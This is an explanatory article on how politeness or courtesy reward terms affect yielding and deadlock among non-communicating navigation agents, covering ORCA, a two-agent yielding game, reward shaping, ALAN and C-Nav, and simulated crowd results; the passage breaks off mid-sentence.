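# Learning to Yield Without Communication: How Courtesy Rewards Shape the Behaviour of Independent Agents

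## Why agents that cannot communicate block each other

Multi-agent navigation means moving several robots, simulated pedestrians or vehicles through shared space so that each reaches its own goal without hitting the others. In many such systems there is no central controller and the agents exchange no messages. Schildbach (2025) points out in *Contingency Model-based Control (CMC) for Communicationless Cooperative Collision Avoidance in Robot Swarms* that radio links suffer delays, lost packets and jamming, so collision avoidance is safer if it depends only on what each robot senses. Schildbach compares this to road traffic, where drivers exchange hardly any messages and rely on common rules. But common rules do not cover every encounter. In October 2026 pedestrians filmed three driverless taxis, a Zoox, a Waymo and a Tesla Cybercab, in a three-way standoff, which Herger (2026) describes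 in *First Robotaxi Triell* as the first of its kind on film.

In the simplest case, two robots meet head-on in a corridor wide enough for one. If both drive on, they collide, and if neither moves, they remain stuck until somebody intervenes. *GameChat* (2025), which presents a system for robots that negotiate in natural language, attributes the standstill to silent agents not knowing which should go first. One robot has to yield, giving up immediate progress by waiting, moving aside or backing up so that the other can pass. People manage this at doorways with a slight change of pace, according to *Multi-Robot Navigation in Social Mini-Games* (Chandra, Singh and colleagues, 2025), a survey of robots in doorways, hallways and intersections, but it is much harder for robots.

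A policy is the rule an agent uses to turn its observations into an action. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns its policy by trial and error, adjusting it to increase a number called the reward. The designer builds this number from reward terms, such as a bonus for reaching the goal and a penalty for a collision. Execution is decentralised when each agent chooses its actions using only its own observations. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes this as aᵢ ~ πᵢ(· | oᵢ), meaning that agent i draws its action aᵢ from its policy πᵢ, given its local observation oᵢ. During training, the training program can often see the whole scene and every agent's action, but the agents then act without this extra information during execution.

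Deadlock is a lasting standstill in which agents block one another and none can progress. *The Before, During and After of Multi-Robot Deadlock* (Grover, Liu and Sycara, 2022) defines a robot as deadlocked if its controller outputs zero velocity although the robot has not reached its goal. Deadlocked robots do not collide, so roboticists treat safety (no collisions) and liveness (continued progress towards the goal) as separate properties. Each robot is stuck in a local minimum, a situation in which every small change looks worse to the agent although a larger detour or retreat would help. When two robots meet head-on in a corridor, moving forward a centimetre brings a collision closer, and moving back a centimetre takes a robot away from its goal. Backing out altogether would free both robots, but neither begins to do so because the first small step back looks worse than staying still.

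### How ORCA avoids collisions and still gets stuck

Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA) illustrates the problem well because it neatly solves the collision half of it. ORCA involves no learning, and each agent runs the same calculation at every time step. *ALAN* (Godoy, Chen and colleagues, 2017) sets out this calculation as the basis for its own method.

The agent first observes the positions and velocities of its neighbours and extends their motion in straight lines. For each neighbour this gives a set of relative velocities that would end in a collision, known as the velocity obstacle. If the current relative velocity lies inside that set, the agent finds **u**, the smallest change in relative velocity that would get the pair out of it. It then takes responsibility for half of **u** and assumes that the neighbour, running the same method, will take the other half. The velocities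 still open to agent i, given neighbour j, form a half-plane:

{ **v** : (**v** − (**v**ᵢ + ½**u**)) · **û** ≥ 0 }

Here **v**ᵢ is the agent's current velocity and **û** is the unit vector in the direction of **u**. The agent must change its velocity by at least half of **u** in the direction that avoids the collision, but is otherwise free to choose. Each neighbour and each wall adds one such half-plane. From the velocities that lie in all of the half-planes, the agent picks the one nearest its preferred velocity, which is normally full speed straight at the goal. This last step is a small linear program, so it runs quickly even in a crowd.

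Suppose two disc-shaped robots, each half a metre in radius, are driving towards each other at 1 m/s with their centres two metres apart. Their relative speed is 2 m/s, and the smallest change in relative velocity that avoids a collision, **u**, has length 1 m/s. In an open hall, each robot makes half of this change by slowing to 0.75 m/s forwards and moving sideways at about 0.43 m/s, one to each side of the line between them. They pass with their edges just touching.

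If the same two robots meet in a corridor exactly one metre wide, the walls rule out any sideways velocity. The half-plane formula then requires each robot's forward speed to be zero or less, so it can only stand still or reverse. Its preferred velocity is 1 m/s forwards, and zero is nearer to that than any reversing speed, so it stops. The other robot stops for the same reason. At the next time step, both repeat the calculation and get the same result. They could still reverse, but they never do because they always pick the allowed velocity nearest to "straight at the goal".

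The collision guarantee offers no way out, since a stationary robot satisfies it. (ORCA's guarantee also covers only a finite time, as Schildbach notes. Schildbach's alternative extends the guarantee by making sure that every robot can always brake to a halt, so standing still is again the safe fallback.)

Agents can block each other even without walls. Godoy and colleagues show three agents whose paths cross in open space. Each agent uses ORCA and heads for its own goal, and the three push against one another, which makes their paths long and inefficient. If one agent briefly adopted a different preferred velocity, it might find more room and relieve the congestion for everyone. Godoy and colleagues' learning method, ALAN, has agents make that switch themselves, partly in response to a reward for politeness.

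Grover and colleagues go further and prove that a standstill is inevitable in some layouts. Their robots use control barrier functions, a technique similar in form to ORCA. Each robot takes the velocity closest to its goal-seeking velocity, subject to a limit on how fast it may approach each neighbour. Two robots start on a straight line, each with its goal on the far side of the other. At first they are far enough apart that the limit has no effect. Then it constrains one robot, and later both. From then on the distance between them shrinks towards the safety margin and their speeds fall to zero, with both still short of their goals. Because the robots and their goals all lie on one line, neither the goal-seeking part of the controller nor the safety limit ever moves them sideways.

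The proof holds for any positive strength of each robot's pull towards its goal, so a designer cannot rely on making one robot pushier than the other to resolve the deadlock. The result does depend on the robots being perfectly aligned. A small nudge would free real robots, but Grover and colleagues caution that the deadlock could recur.

Agents that cannot communicate can block each other when their situations are symmetric. Two robots at a doorway have the same incentives and information, and it works equally well for either to go first. Chandra and colleagues conclude that ORCA and its variants can stall in head-on hallway and doorway encounters unless designers add a priority rule or another way to break the tie. Learned policies also stall in doorways. *Deadlock-Free Hybrid RL-MAPF Framework for Zero-Shot Multi-Robot Navigation* (2025) treats it as a sign of a stand-off when neighbouring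 robots slow down together without getting closer to their goals.

### A two-agent yielding game

A small game, with penalties invented for illustration, suggests that making robots more considerate does less on its own to stop them blocking each other than one might expect.

Two agents reach the corridor at the same moment, and each must choose to go or yield without knowing the other's choice. If one goes and the other yields, the first gets no penalty and the second gets a penalty of 2 for the delay. If both go, they collide or jam, and each gets a penalty of 10. If both yield, each gets a penalty of 5. This is mutual yielding, a stall in which every agent waits for another to go first.

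Courtesy is a weight w between 0 and 1. Each agent gives the other's cost weight w and its own cost weight 1 − w. At w = 0 the agents are selfish, at w = 0.5 they count both costs equally, and at w = 1 each cares only about the other's cost. Economists have used this form for some time. *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games* (2011) describes an earlier model that splits the weight between a player's own cost and the summed costs of everyone else.

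Two outcomes are stable at every value of w: the first agent goes and the second yields, or the reverse. Both are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither agent could do better by changing its choice alone. But agents that run the same policy and see mirror images of the same scene have no basis for taking different roles. What remains for them is the symmetric mixed equilibrium, in which each goes with the same probability p and neither option is better than the other. The weighted costs are:

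- going: 10p + 2w(1 − p)
- yielding: 2(1 − w)p + 5(1 − p)

Setting the two equal gives p = (5 − 2w)/13. The rest follows by multiplying probabilities.

| Weight on the other's cost (w) | Each agent goes | Both go | Exactly one goes | Both yield | Average cost per agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 15% | 47% | 38% | 3.85 |
| 0.5 | 31% | 9% | 43% | 48% | 3.77 |
| 1 | 23% | 5% | 36% | 59% | 3.85 |

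Courtesy reduces collisions from 15% of meetings to 5%, but it also makes stalls more common. The share of meetings in which exactly one agent goes, the only good outcome, falls from 47% to 36%. The average cost hardly changes. Even at w = 0.5, where it is lowest because each agent is in effect minimising the pair's total cost, it falls by only about 2%. Two agents that care only about each other do exactly as badly as two that care only about themselves. A simple rule, such as giving way to whoever comes from the north, would bring the average cost down to 1.

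A courtesy weight changes how willing an agent is to yield but doesn't determine which agent goes first. Different penalties would shift the percentages, and a much higher collision penalty would make the gain from courtesy look larger, but the order would still be undecided.

Unlike the agents in this game, real agents can try again after a stall, and a second draw may break the tie. Even so, if both agents kept drawing with the same odds, three stalls in a row would occur in about 5% of meetings at w = 0 and 21% at w = 1. Real agents' views are also rarely exact mirror images of each other, and learning can amplify a small difference. The corridor is an anti-coordination game, where each player does best by doing the opposite of the other. *Empathy in Bimatrix Games* (2017) shows that in these games the mixed equilibrium is unstable and the two one-sided outcomes are stable. If one agent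 goes slightly more often than p, the other does better to yield, which gives the first even more reason to go. Agents that train together and can tell their roles apart may therefore develop a convention without anyone designing one. Whether they do depends on what they can observe and how they train, and the size of the courtesy weight does not determine it.

(The corridor differs from the better-known game of Chicken. In the payoff order that *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (2026) uses for Chicken, a player prefers mutual yielding to yielding alone. In a corridor mutual yielding is worse, because nobody gets through.)

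Larger games give similar reason for caution. *The Robust Price of Anarchy of Altruistic Games* (2011) bounds how much worse an equilibrium can be than the best possible arrangement when players give some weight to the group's total cost. The worst case becomes more severe as altruism increases in congestion games, where players share roads or other resources that slow down with use, and in games where players split the cost of shared facilities. However, it improves in one simple class of congestion games and stays constant in another family of games. These bounds describe the worst equilibrium and reveal little about the typical one, but they show that more concern for others does not always help.

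### Courtesy terms change the objective

Designers often add rewards just to speed up learning. A robot rewarded only when it reaches its destination may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so the designer also gives it a small reward for each step in the right direction. This is called reward shaping. The risk is that the agent will learn to collect the extra rewards and neglect the task.

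Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which additions are harmless for a single agent. The designer assigns every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and pays the agent the change in potential as it moves from state s to state s′:

F(s, s′) = βΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor β makes later rewards count for less. An addition of this form leaves the best policy unchanged. Without more knowledge of the environment, other additions can make a worse policy score highest, and Ng and colleagues trace several well-known "bugs" in shaped rewards to this.

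The corridor shows why the form of the shaping reward matters. If the potential is minus the distance to the goal in metres and there is no discounting, a robot gains 1 point for each metre it moves towards the goal and loses 1 for each metre it moves away. A robot that backs up three metres to let another pass loses 3 points, then regains them when it drives forward again. The shaping rewards over a whole journey add up to the final potential minus the starting potential, so the retreat does not change the total.

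Now suppose the designer gives the robot 1 point each time another robot gets past it. Nothing cancels that point. A policy that backs out of the corridor can now score higher than one that does not, as the designer intended. But a policy that stays at the corridor's entrance and collects points by letting others pass may score higher than both.

The distinction also applies to several agents. *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games* (2014) proves that potential-based additions do not change a game's Nash equilibria, whereas rewarding one agent for another's success can change them. In *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting although both would be better off cooperating. If each player's reward is replaced with the sum of the two, mutual cooperation becomes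 the only equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán accepts that this may be the right engineering decision, but insists that designers report it as a change to the problem and not as a faster way of solving the old one. In the yielding game, raising w from 0 to 1 lowered the probability that an agent goes at equilibrium from 5/13 to 3/13, which a potential-based term could not have done.

Potential-based shaping preserves the set of equilibria, but it can still affect which of them the agents learn, as Garrido-Merchán also notes. In a corridor with two equally good solutions, a reward for progress could influence which robot learns to go first, even though it does not reward courtesy.

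Agents with a courtesy term in their reward maximise a different quantity from agents without one, so their reward totals are not comparable. A fair test of the term needs a measure outside the reward, such as travel time, collisions or the share of agents that reach their goals.

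## The politeness reward in ALAN and how an agent learns to back up

An ORCA agent stalls in a narrow corridor because it always prefers full speed towards its goal. ALAN (Adaptive Learning Approach for Multi-Agent Navigation) leaves ORCA unchanged but varies the preferred velocity it receives. An ALAN agent can prefer to move backwards for a moment, and ORCA handles this the same way as forward motion. Getting the agent to choose this is difficult because backing up takes it away from its goal.

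An early form of the reward appears in *ε-UCB for Action Selection in Multi Agent Navigation*, by Godoy, Karamouzas and colleagues. *Adaptive Learning for Multi-Agent Navigation* (Godoy, Karamouzas and colleagues, 2015) introduced the name ALAN, and the 2017 paper extends that version. The reward has the same two parts throughout, but its weights and the available actions changed, which affects whether an agent gets more reward by backing up.

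### One decision cycle

In the 2017 version, Godoy and colleagues have each agent repeat these steps until it reaches its goal:

1. The agent picks a preferred velocity, **p**, from a fixed set of eight. All have a speed of 1.5 m/s. They point towards the goal, directly away from it, and at 45°, 90° and 135° to either side.
2. ORCA takes **p** and returns the nearest velocity that avoids collisions, **v**.
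3. The agent moves at **v** for 50 milliseconds.
4. The agent scores its choice by comparing **v** with the direction of the goal and with **p**.
5. About every 0.2 seconds, the agent uses its recent scores to pick again. Between picks it keeps the same **p**, and only ORCA recalculates.

Each choice lasts for several ORCA cycles, so the neighbours have time to react before the agent judges the result. The agents choose at slightly different, random times, and Godoy and colleagues add a little random noise to the preferred velocities. Two agents in mirror-image positions have identical rewards, but this randomness and a random element in the choice itself allow them to end up in different roles.

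The 2015 version had only five actions: forwards, 45° left, 45° right, backwards and stop. The 2017 set has no stop action, so an agent cannot choose to wait. It stands still only when ORCA leaves it no better option.

### Scoring progress and politeness

The score has two terms. Progress is how fast the agent actually moves towards its goal, where **g** is a vector of length 1 pointing at the goal:

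progress = **v** · **g**

Politeness is the match between the velocity the agent preferred and the one it got:

politeness = **v** · **p**

The dot multiplies the lengths of two vectors and the cosine of the angle between them. It is large when both are long and point the same way, zero when they are at right angles or one of them is zero, and negative when they point in opposing directions. The coordination factor γ sets the balance:

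R = (1 − γ) × progress + γ × politeness

The politeness term relies on ORCA altering a preferred velocity only when it would lead to a collision. So if **v** is close to **p**, the agent has presumably not got in anyone's way.

Speeds here are fractions of the maximum, so full speed is 1. When nothing obstructs the agent, **v** equals **p**, politeness is 1, and a move at angle θ to the goal scores (1 − γ)cos θ + γ. Godoy and colleagues chose γ = 0.4, so an unobstructed move scores 1 straight ahead, 0.82 at 45°, 0.4 sideways, −0.02 at 135° and −0.2 straight back. Without the politeness term, the last three scores would be 0, −0.71 and −1.

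If ORCA reduces a move to a standstill, the move scores 0 whatever its direction, because **v** is zero in both terms of the reward. An agent facing a jam in open space therefore scores higher by stepping aside (0.4) than by pressing on (0). If the reward counted only progress, both would score 0.

Godoy and colleagues keep γ below 1 because at γ = 1 every free direction would score the same, and an agent might never reach its goal. The politeness term is also not one of the harmless, potential-based additions that Ng, Harada and Russell identified, because an agent that walks freely in a circle back to its starting point collects politeness reward all the way round. ALAN agents do not exploit this because they compare the immediate scores of single moves, not total rewards over a journey, and a free move straight to the goal always scores highest.

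Because of that short horizon, the score doesn't count the long delay an agent may avoid by retreating to clear a corridor. Godoy and colleagues list this among ALAN's limitations, since agents judge actions by past observations and ignore long-term consequences. The politeness term partly compensates by reducing the immediate loss in score from backing up.

### Choosing by trial and error

ALAN treats each decision as a multi-armed bandit problem, named after a gambler who must divide a limited number of plays between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay better. In ALAN, the slot machines correspond to the eight preferred velocities. The agent keeps one value for each velocity and has no model of the scene.

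An agent could in principle calculate all eight scores without trying any actions, by simulating how its neighbours would respond to each one, but in 2015 Godoy and colleagues judged this too slow for real-time use. Trying actions is much faster. In the 2017 version, choosing an action takes about 3 microseconds, compared with about 15 for ORCA's own calculation.

Standard bandit methods have guarantees when the rewards for each action do not drift over time. In a crowd, these rewards change constantly, partly because neighbouring agents are also experimenting. Godoy and colleagues argue that an individual agent still goes through fairly steady periods. Their example is a lone agent walking towards an oncoming group. Its best action is to go straight until it senses the group, then move sideways, then go straight again once they have passed each other.

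To keep up with such changes, an ALAN agent stores only the latest score for each action and discards it after 2 seconds, or about ten decisions. An action with no stored score counts as 0. The agent therefore seldom experiments while its current action is scoring well, but if that score is below 0, any action without a stored score ranks higher.

This learning is much more limited than training a policy over many practice runs. The rule for choosing is fixed in advance, and only the eight remembered values change. When an agent backs out of one corridor, it no longer stores what it learned there by the time it reaches the next.

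The agent picks at random, with better actions more likely. The probability of action a is given by the softmax formula, where τ is a setting called the temperature and the sum runs over all eight actions:

P(a) = exp(R(a)/τ) / Σ exp(R(b)/τ)

The lower the temperature, the more strongly the agent favours the action with the highest score. At ALAN's setting of τ = 0.2, an action that scores 0.2 higher than another is about 2.7 times as likely to be chosen. The table applies the formula to two moments that Godoy and colleagues report for one agent, one in open space and one in congestion. Each weight is exp(R/0.2), and each probability is that weight divided by the total of the weights in its column.

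| Action | Open space: score | Weight | Probability | Congestion: score | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (towards the goal) | 0.997 | 146.2 | 94.1% | −0.05 | 0.78 | 5.5% |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% | −0.42 | 0.12 | 0.9% |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% | −0.54 | 0.07 | 0.5% |
| 3 | 0.147 | 2.09 | 1.3% | 0 | 1 | 7.1% |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.001 | 1.01 | 7.1% |
| 5 | 0.145 | 2.06 | 1.3% | −0.192 | 0.38 | 2.7% |
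| 6 (left) | 0 | 1 | 0.6% | 0.456 | 9.78 | 69.2% |
| 7 | 0 | 1 | 0.6% | 0 | 1 | 7.1% |

The published figures for the top actions are 94.1% and 69.3%, and the small difference in the second comes from rounding in the printed scores. In open space the agent nearly always heads for its goal, but it chooses another action about 6% of the time, or once every three or four seconds at five decisions a second. In congestion the score for heading toward the goal has fallen just below zero, and the agent mostly moves left.

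The 2015 version avoided stray moves with a rule called "win-stay, lose-shift". An agent moving freely towards its goal did not explore. Once something obstructed it, its chance of exploring rose by 0.1 at each decision until it found a better move or the way cleared.

The scores in the table do not quite fit the stated settings. Godoy and colleagues say they used γ = 0.4 in all ALAN experiments, but at that value a free move at 135° scores −0.02. The first column lists 0.147 and 0.145, which are close to the 0.146 produced by γ = 0.5, the 2015 setting. The difference hardly matters for most moves, but it matters for retreating.

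### Two agents in a corridor

Godoy and colleagues illustrate the politeness term with two agents that meet in the middle of a narrow corridor. If the agents score only their progress, one slowly pushes the other out. If they also score politeness, one eventually learns that it can move backwards without constraining the other, and backs out without being pushed. Both then reach their goals sooner.

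The paper gives no scores for this example, so the figures below come from applying its formulas to an idealised case. The two agents, A and B, are touching, the corridor is exactly one agent wide, full speed is 1 and γ is 0.4.

At the standstill, A's forward push produces no movement and scores 0. Nothing blocks A from retreating, so a retreat scores 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 1 = −0.2. The politeness term has reduced the penalty for retreating from 1 to 0.2, but pushing still scores higher, so an agent that always took its best-scoring action would never back up.

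Exploration gets A moving. If A has not tried retreating in the past 2 seconds, retreating has a score of 0, the same as every other action, and A picks it one time in eight. After trying it, A remembers a score of −0.2, and the chance drops to about 5%. Two seconds later, A forgets the bad score and the chance recovers. The short memory helps here because A keeps retrying an action that scored poorly the last time.

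One such retreat lasts 0.2 seconds and covers about 30 centimetres, which is not enough to clear a corridor. A will keep retreating only if that becomes its better option, and B's response can make this happen. When A gives way, B has room to advance, so B's forward action now scores up to 1. If its other actions score 0, B will repeat the forward action about 95% of the time.

Suppose A then stops and B arrives at full speed. ORCA splits the necessary change equally, so B slows to 0.5 and A has to back away at 0.5. If A still prefers to go forwards, its progress, politeness and score are all −0.5. If it chooses to back up, it scores −0.2, so yielding is now the better choice.

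More generally, if B pushes A back at speed b, A's forward push scores −b at every value of γ. A free retreat scores 2γ − 1, so retreating scores higher once b exceeds 1 − 2γ, which is 0.2 at γ = 0.4. The last column of the next table applies the softmax formula for the case where B pushes at speed 0.5. It assumes that A has a recent score for all eight actions and that the walls cancel any sideways motion.

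| γ | Score of a free retreat | B's push needed for retreat to beat pushing | Share of A's choices that point backwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1 | more than 1 (impossible) | 14% |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | more than 0.6 | 31% |
| 0.4 | −0.2 | more than 0.2 | 58% |
| 0.5 | 0 | any | 71% |
| 0.6 | 0.2 | none | 82% |

The top row fits the slow pushing that Godoy and colleagues describe for agents that score only progress. A keeps resisting, and B pushes it back at half speed. At γ = 0.4, A chooses to move back more than half the time. A real agent would show a weaker preference, because some of its eight scores would have lapsed to 0, making it more likely to try those actions again.

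In ALAN, a chance retreat by A or B settles which of them yields, and the other agent's advance then reinforces the result. Like the courtesy weight in the yielding game, γ does not determine which agent yields.

The outcome also depends on the unit of speed. Progress grows in proportion to speed, but politeness grows with its square, because both **v** and **p** get longer. At speed s, a free retreat breaks even with standing still when γ = 1/(1 + s). The 2017 table of scores fits a full speed of 1, which puts the break-even point at 0.5. In metres per second, full speed is 1.5 and the break-even point is 0.4, the value Godoy and colleagues chose. Their 2015 paper uses those units in its example, where a retreating agent gets −1.5 for progress and 2.25 for politeness. With equal weights, the total is +0.375, so a blocked agent would prefer backing up to standing still even without a push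 from the other side. The same γ can therefore make retreat worthwhile in one program but not in another, only because they use different units of speed.

### What the politeness score measures

An agent that exchanges no messages cannot know what velocity its neighbour would have preferred. Remy, Chang and Leung similarly point out in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions* (2026) that an agent must know other agents' objectives to give them weight, and that inferring those objectives from behaviour is still an open problem. ALAN avoids this by using only the agent's own two velocities. Godoy and colleagues rely on ORCA's equal sharing of collision avoidance to link these velocities to the effect on the neighbour. They reason that if both agents deviate to avoid a collision, a large change to one agent's velocity represents "a deviation of the same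 magnitude" for the other.

In the corridor, this holds at the standstill, where both agents prefer a speed of 1 and get 0, but it fails as soon as one pushes the other back. If B pushes A back at 0.5 while both still prefer to go forwards at 1, A's velocity differs from its preference by 1.5 and B's by only 0.5. The equal split applies to the change from the agents' current velocities, whereas the politeness score compares their new velocities with their preferred ones, which can be far from the current ones.

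These scores are the reverse of what a measure of courtesy should give. B gets a politeness of +0.5 while pushing its neighbour backwards, and A gets −0.5. The term measures how much an agent's surroundings obstruct it. That can still be useful in a corridor, because the agent losing ground has the stronger incentive to change course, and its retreat frees both agents. But this makes the weaker agent give way and gives B no incentive to consider the delay it causes.

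Equal sharing is an assumption. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (Remy, Fridovich-Keil and Leung, 2024) defines an agent's responsibility as its willingness to deviate from what it would otherwise do so that an encounter stays safe. The model finds the safe motions that minimise a weighted sum of the agents' squared deviations, so an agent with a larger weight deviates less. Suppose two agents with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 must change their speeds by a total of 1 m/s. Without the model's small correction terms, the first changes by 0.2 m/s and the second by 0.8 m/s. If the first agent assumed that its neighbour deviated equally, it would underestimate the neighbour's deviation by a factor of four.

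In ALAN's simulations every agent runs ORCA, so the equal split is built in, but it would not be among people. Remy and colleagues (2026) fit a version of the model to recorded traffic and predict a range of possible splits for each scene, arguing that a single fixed split cannot capture how much people's behaviour varies.

Walls also distort the score, because ORCA treats them as further limits on velocity. An agent that heads at 45° into a wall running alongside its path slides along it at a speed of 0.71, and its politeness falls from 1 to 0.5 even if no other agent is present.

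The formula can reward an agent for backing up or stepping aside, but not for waiting, which is the simplest way to yield. The early paper on ε-UCB counts both stopping and moving away from the goal as "polite" behaviour, since both yield to others. But an agent that prefers to stop has a **p** of zero, so its politeness is zero however much its neighbours benefit. An agent that waits at a doorway to let others through therefore gets the same politeness score as one pushing against a jam.

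In a very dense crowd, the score no longer reflects the agent's effect on others. Neighbours may push an agent so hard that it moves at the same velocity whichever of the eight actions it chooses. Its progress is then the same for every action, and only the politeness reward differs. The highest score goes to the preferred velocity closest to the direction in which the crowd is already carrying the agent, even though the choice makes no difference to anyone.

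Members of the same group later replaced the measure. Godoy, Guy and colleagues (2020), in *C-Nav*, score an action by how little it impedes a neighbour j:

politeness towards j = maximum speed − |j's intended velocity − j's resulting velocity|

In the corridor, with a maximum speed of 1, this score reverses the earlier result, and B, the agent doing the pushing, now scores lower than A. B pushes A back at −0.5 when A intends to move at +1, so B scores 1 − 1.5 = −0.5. A slows B to 0.5 when B intends to move at 1, so A scores 1 − 0.5 = +0.5.

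To calculate this, each C-Nav agent broadcasts its identity and intended velocity to those nearby. It also simulates each of its eight actions before choosing one, which the 2015 paper had ruled out as too slow. To limit the computation, it looks only two time steps ahead and ignores neighbours that are farther from its goal than it is. Its reward includes the effect on at most four neighbours, those whose motion differs most from what they intended.

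C-Nav agents lost less time to encounters than ALAN agents in all six simulated scenarios. The new definition of politeness may not explain the whole difference, because C-Nav agents also look ahead, while ALAN agents learn by trying. C-Nav does not depend on agents sharing the avoiding movement equally. Godoy and colleagues tested this by changing ORCA so that each agent makes the whole movement itself instead of half. When two groups of nine met in a corridor, adding C-Nav to this version cut the time lost from 19.1 to 7.7 seconds.

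C-Nav's best weight on politeness was also higher, at 0.8 in most scenarios compared with ALAN's 0.4. The two politeness terms have different scales, so the weights are not directly comparable, but a measure of the neighbour's obstruction may well deserve more weight than a measure of the agent's own. However, only agents that can broadcast can use the neighbour's obstruction. Without the messages, C-Nav agents judge actions by their own progress.

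## What the politeness reward achieved in eight simulated crowds

ALAN's politeness score measures courtesy only indirectly, but it could still shorten journeys. Godoy and colleagues tested ALAN in eight simulated scenarios and averaged each result over 30 runs.

| Scenario | Agents | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | 5 | Get past a set of block-shaped obstacles |
| Deadlock | 10 | Pass through a long corridor with room for one agent at a time, starting from both ends |
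| Incoming | 16 | One agent walks towards a group of 15 |
| Bidirectional | 18 | Two groups of nine meet in a wider corridor |
| Congested | 32 | Leave a hallway through a narrow exit |
| Circle | 80 | Walk from one point on a circle to the opposite point |
| Intersection | 80 | Four streams meet at a crossing |
| Crowd | 400 | Walk between random points in a square room |

Each agent is a disc one metre across with a top speed of 1.5 m/s. It senses other agents within 15 metres and obstacles within one metre.

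The results use a measure called interaction overhead. It starts from the agents' travel times in a run:

T = mean travel time + 3 × standard deviation

The overhead is T minus what T would be if every agent took its shortest path at full speed, unobstructed. If travel times follow a bell curve, about 99.7% of agents arrive within T, and at least 89% do so whatever the distribution. The overhead therefore reflects the delay of the slowest agents, and the average agent usually loses much less time.

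Because T gives so much weight to spread, the measure penalises solutions in which some agents wait for others. Suppose ten agents could each cross an empty corridor in 20 seconds. If five do so while the other five wait and take 40 seconds, the average delay is 10 seconds but the overhead is about 42. If all ten take 40 seconds, the average delay doubles but the overhead falls to 20. Some overhead is therefore unavoidable in the Deadlock scenario, where one side has to wait for the other.

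Godoy and colleagues treat an overhead of zero as the best possible result, but the formula allows negative values. If two agents need at least 10 and 30 seconds but both take 30, the spread in travel times disappears and the overhead is about −32 seconds. This matters most in the Crowd scenario, where random goals give the agents journeys of different lengths.

### ALAN compared with ORCA and random moves

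Godoy and colleagues compared ALAN with ORCA alone and with a version of ORCA in which each agent picks one of the eight preferred velocities at random every one, two or three seconds. The random agents have no reward and learn nothing, so they show how much a crowd gains just from its members not always heading straight for their goals. The table gives the interaction overhead in seconds.

| Scenario | ORCA | Random, every 1 s | Random, every 2 s | Random, every 3 s | ALAN |
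|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks | never finishes | 48.2 | 106.6 | 151.9 | 15.7 |
| Deadlock | never finishes | 337.5 | 553.2 | 768.9 | 74.4 |
| Incoming | 19.8 | 12.7 | 10.6 | 10.9 | 3.9 |
| Bidirectional | 94.9 | 37.7 | 34.4 | 36.4 | 33.9 |
| Congested | 299.7 | 238.2 | 290.3 | 263.4 | 149.5 |
| Circle | 27.4 | 49.4 | 31.8 | 28.6 | 33.4 |
| Intersection | 178.2 | 164.0 | 166.2 | 129.6 | 115.6 |
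| Crowd | 144.6 | 151.6 | 138.5 | 137.9 | 107.9 |

ALAN halves ORCA's overhead at the congested exit. All ten ALAN agents also get through the corridor that ORCA agents never clear, with less than a quarter of the best random variant's overhead.

Random moves account for a good part of the improvement elsewhere. In the Bidirectional scenario, they cut ORCA's overhead from 94.9 to 34.4 seconds, and ALAN's learning and reward together reduce it by only another half second. The best random variant achieves 78% of ALAN's improvement over ORCA in the Intersection scenario, 58% in Incoming, 41% in Congested and 18% in Crowd.

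The best interval between random moves depends on the scenario. In the Deadlock corridor, agents do best when they change direction every second, because they are stuck until one of them backs out. On the circle, where they are mostly free to walk, they do best when they change direction least often. An ALAN agent can adjust to both because it explores more when its current move scores badly.

An agent using ALAN still explores a little when nothing is in its way. Godoy and colleagues attribute ALAN's poor result on the circle to this exploration; its overhead there is 22% higher than ORCA's. Their 2015 version had a rule against such exploration. When two agents crossed the path of 24 others, that version beat ORCA, while two selection methods without the rule did worse than ORCA.

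The comparison with random moves also favours ALAN because the random agents choose from the plain set of eight velocities, while the ALAN figures come from a set that an offline search had optimised on five of the scenarios (Blocks, Deadlock, Incoming, Congested and Circle). On the three scenarios the search did not use, ALAN's overhead is 1%, 11% and 22% below that of the best random variant. On four of the five it did use (all but Circle), ALAN's overhead is 37% to 78% below. The scenarios differ in other ways, but some of ALAN's lead probably comes from its optimised set of moves.

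Godoy and colleagues also tested two models of pedestrian behaviour. One, which predicts collisions and steers to avoid them, beat ALAN in the Incoming scenario. Its collision-avoidance rule led the 15 agents in the group to make room without any reward for politeness, and the lone agent walked straight through.

### Varying the weight on politeness

ORCA, the random variants and the pedestrian models differ from ALAN in several ways, so comparing them with ALAN does not isolate the effect of the politeness term. In a better test, Godoy and colleagues varied only γ, the weight on politeness, using values from 0 to 0.9 in all eight scenarios with the plain set of eight moves.

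Removing politeness (γ = 0) clearly hurt performance only in the Deadlock scenario, though it hurt slightly in Intersection. In the other six scenarios, overhead was lowest at γ values below 0.5 and varied little within that range. Godoy and colleagues published these results as curves without numerical values or significance tests, so the small differences are uncertain.

The Deadlock result fits the two-agent corridor example, where, without the politeness term, retreating could never outscore pushing. In the experiment, values between 0.3 and 0.6 worked best.

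Where agents have more room, they can do well without the politeness term. An agent blocked by a crowd can try stepping sideways, get round the jam, and soon earn progress reward. The Blocks scenario hardly tests yielding, since the main obstacles cannot move. ORCA agents, which have no map, get stuck behind these obstacles, but even random sideways steps eventually free them.

An earlier sweep also suggests that politeness matters most when two groups want to pass through the same gap in opposite directions. In 2015 Godoy and colleagues varied γ from 0 to 1 in four scenarios, using the older set of five moves and the older selection rule. They singled out the Deadlock corridor and a narrow exit with 20 agents on each side as scenarios where polite moves by some agents helped. They also considered politeness important at the Congested exit, where everyone is going the same way, but low values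 of γ did no significant harm there in the later sweep.

Values above 0.6 noticeably slowed the agents in every scenario. Godoy and colleagues' explanation is that the agents become too deferent to one another. The scoring formula suggests a further reason. Suppose an agent in open space happens to be walking directly away from its goal. Like the free retreat in the corridor, this move scores 2γ − 1. If the agent has no other recent scores, the softmax formula gives the probability that it will choose to walk away from its goal again:

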